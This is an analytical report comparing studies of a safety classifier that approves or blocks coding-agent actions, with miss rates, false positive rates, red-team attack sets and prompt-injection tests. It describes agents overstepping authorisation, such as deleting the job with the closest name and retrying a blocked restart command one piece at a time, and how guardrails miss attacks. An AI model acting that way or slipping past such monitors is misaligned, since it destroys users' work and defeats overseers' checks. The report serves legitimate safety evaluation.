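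Requests about production systems made the classifier block more actions, but didn't make it much better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. It missed 75% of dangerous actions for these requests, compared with 88% for the rest, and wrongly blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9%. Some of the wrong blocks are near-duplicates, because agents often responded to a blocked restart command by trying the restarts one at a time.

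The test used so few requests that chance could have affected the miss rate, but chance alone doesn't explain why it is so high. Ji and colleagues give a 95% range of 73.8% to 87.4%, after allowing for the similarity of actions within a request. Some labels may also be wrong, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. If 12% of all 253 labels were wrong, and every error had turned a harmless action into an apparent miss, the miss rate would still be about 76%.

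Ji and colleagues do not think their result conflicts with Anthropic's 17%. They attribute the gap to the workload, since they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items side by side, while Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work. That is a good reason not to read 81% as the miss rate in everyday use, but the situations they tested are realistic. In one case from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

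The high miss rate is also consistent with auto mode's small effect on results. The same agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without permission checks and 42 with auto mode, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test by Yang and colleagues described earlier falls between the two, with a miss rate of 54% and a false positive rate of 37%.

### Comparison with human reviewers

A miss rate of 17% might be an improvement over a person who approves nearly everything. In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on running without permission checks but arguably a step back from careful manual review. It later tested how carefully people review actions in practice.

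In results published in August 2026, Anthropic reported on 1,053 paid professional testers who took part in what they knew to be a coding study. They did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands:

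| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

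The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second layer. They caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review everything it let through would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

This design measures only recall, because every planted command was dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report a false positive rate for the version it tested, or the share of harmless requests that the testers refused. The March false positive rate of 0.4% makes it unlikely that auto mode scored higher by blocking nearly everything, but it comes from an earlier version.

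The testers also worked in a test environment set up for the study, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read commands more carefully. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to spot than an agent's plausible mistakes. The gap is wide enough that auto mode would probably still have caught more than typical users do, but the study doesn't show how it compares with an attentive expert.

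Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of violations, so they are not miss rates. The comparison was not randomised, and users who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

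### Synthetic attacks

The 7% comes from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

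Some of that improvement is on attacks that Anthropic had seen before making the changes, so the set that Apollo held back is a better test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of these attacks too, the new one would have missed about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unseen attacks.

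Anthropic does not report the number of attacks or any change in the false positive rate. Readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the classifier became better at recognising attacks or more likely to block any action. Anthropic also warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises two questions about the labels behind such figures. The first is whether a guardrail should block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when it takes effect. An evaluator who expects the earlier block will count the later one as a miss. The second is what counts as user authorisation during a task that runs for hours or days.

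For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a separate evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. With the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, which fits 2 successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent, and the result is mainly evidence about how well the models themselves resist prompt injection.

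### A measurement by whole runs

Sistla and colleagues measured auto mode in November 2026 as a comparison for Tether, which caught every attack within its scope. They used an open-source implementation of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, and scored whole runs. They also tried a second configuration, in which the classifier received Tether's written policy and lists of what each task permitted:

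| Configuration | Attack runs caught (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) | 67% | 91.6% |
| With the written policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) | 85% | 89.2% |

The policy removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong blocks, many of which had stopped file edits that the task explicitly allowed. Precision rose by 18 percentage points, but auto mode missed eight more attacks. Verdicts also varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same run, so small differences between configurations mean little.

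The false positive rate of 9.7% and Anthropic's 0.4% may describe similar behaviour. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 9.7% of runs that contain about 25 such calls.

Scoring by run has the opposite effect on misses and lowers their rate. Suppose each attack took two steps, and blocking either one counted as a catch. A classifier with an independent 29% chance of missing each step would miss both in 8.4% of attacks, the miss rate Sistla and colleagues found.

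The overall rates also combine two very different benchmarks. On LinuxArena, auto mode caught 97.9% of the attack runs and blocked 5.7% of the harmless ones. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it caught 86.9% of the attack runs and blocked 35.3% of the harmless ones. The attack runs in both benchmarks also include an ordinary task, so wrongly blocking that task may sometimes have counted as catching the attack. If auto mode wrongly blocked the ordinary task in 35.3% of the MonitoringBenchHonest attack runs, independently of the attack, it responded to the attack itself in only about 80% of them.

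All these runs fell within Tether's scope, and auto mode might do better or worse on the attacks that the researchers left out.

### Dangerous and harmless tasks that look the same

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 96%, well above the range in the heading, but it did not test auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The tests, run in October, used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the classifier. The 96% comes from a benchmark that pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that has the same request and the same command. Auto mode blocked the command in 4 of the dangerous tasks and 4 of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate was 3.9%.

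A guardrail that decides from the request and the command alone has to treat each pair alike, so lowering its threshold would raise both rates. Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with their own check, which shows the same OpenAI model what the command does in an isolated test run. The check blocked 62.7% of the harmful commands and 2.0% of the harmless ones. This is a practical example of Ray's result that better information can reduce both kinds of error.

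On their other benchmark, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, a figure readers could easily mistake for a miss rate. But the agent caused harm in only 19.7% of tasks without any approval system, so most of the safe outcomes needed no block. Even the five-point difference is not purely the effect of auto mode, because the agent without an approval system ran in different software.

### What each difference between the tests can explain

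The measurements differ in almost every respect that affects a miss rate:

| Source and date | Version | Cases | Labels | Unit | Missed | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March | Sonnet 4.6 classifier | 52 real overeager actions, 10,000 real calls | Refusals and later checks for the 52, not explained for the 10,000 | Action | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March | Sonnet 4.6 classifier | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Created as violations | Attempt | 5.7% | – |
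| Ji and colleagues, April | Auto mode as of April | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | Fixed rule, applied by Claude Opus | Action | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, August | Not stated | 1,053 planted commands | Created as violations | Command | 11.0% | – |
| Anthropic with Apollo, August | Before and after changes | Synthetic attacks, number not given | Created as violations | Attack | 12%, then 7% | – |
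| Wu and colleagues, October | Claude Code 2.1.288 with an OpenAI classifier | 102 dangerous tasks and 102 harmless versions | Created in pairs | Task | 96% | 3.9% |
| Sistla and colleagues, November | Open-source implementation with Sonnet 5 | 344 attack runs, 1,590 harmless runs | From the benchmarks | Run | 8.4% | 9.7% |

Chance alone could explain the difference between 17% and 11%, because the 17% comes from only 52 actions. It can't explain the difference between 17% and 81%, because the ranges for those two rates are far apart.

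The version probably explains little of that gap either, since the two tests were run within about a month of each other. It may matter more over the whole year, because auto mode has changed several times since March. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation from late November lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier. The classifier's input now also includes the project's written instructions for Claude and, before a command that could discard work, whether any of that work is unsaved. Only Apollo's test, among those in the table, ran two versions on the same cases, and the changes lowered the miss rate by 5 percentage points.

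Some of the missed actions counted in the 81% never reached the classifier. Excluding such actions lowers the miss rate to 70.3%, which closes about a sixth of the 64-point gap with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic does not state whether any of its 52 actions also never reached the classifier.

Differences in labeling could explain more of the gap, but the published data are not enough to measure how much. Ji and colleagues counted an action as a violation if it affected anything outside a fixed list. Anthropic's set contains actions that an employee refused or a later check flagged. Some actions that break the fixed rule might not have bothered the employee and would therefore be missing from Anthropic's set.

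The unit of measurement matters most when comparing Sistla and colleagues' results with the others. A miss rate of 29% per step could become 8.4% per run, and a false positive rate of 0.4% per call could become 9.7% per run. The unit can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%, because both rates are measured per action.

The remaining possible cause is the difference in test cases, and there is direct evidence that this has a large effect even when the guardrail and the method stay the same. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the miss rate ranged from 53% to 93% across the four tasks, partly because the share of actions that reached the classifier varied. In the test by Sistla and colleagues, the miss rate was 2.1% on one benchmark and 13.1% on the other. Running the current version on the requests from April would show how much of the 81% remains.

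Until someone does that, an operator has to choose the test that most resembles the work. If users give an agent vague instructions about shared servers, the results for ambiguous requests are more relevant than the 7% figure, even though those results are older. If the main worry is an obviously destructive command that a tired user would approve, the comparison with human testers is more informative.
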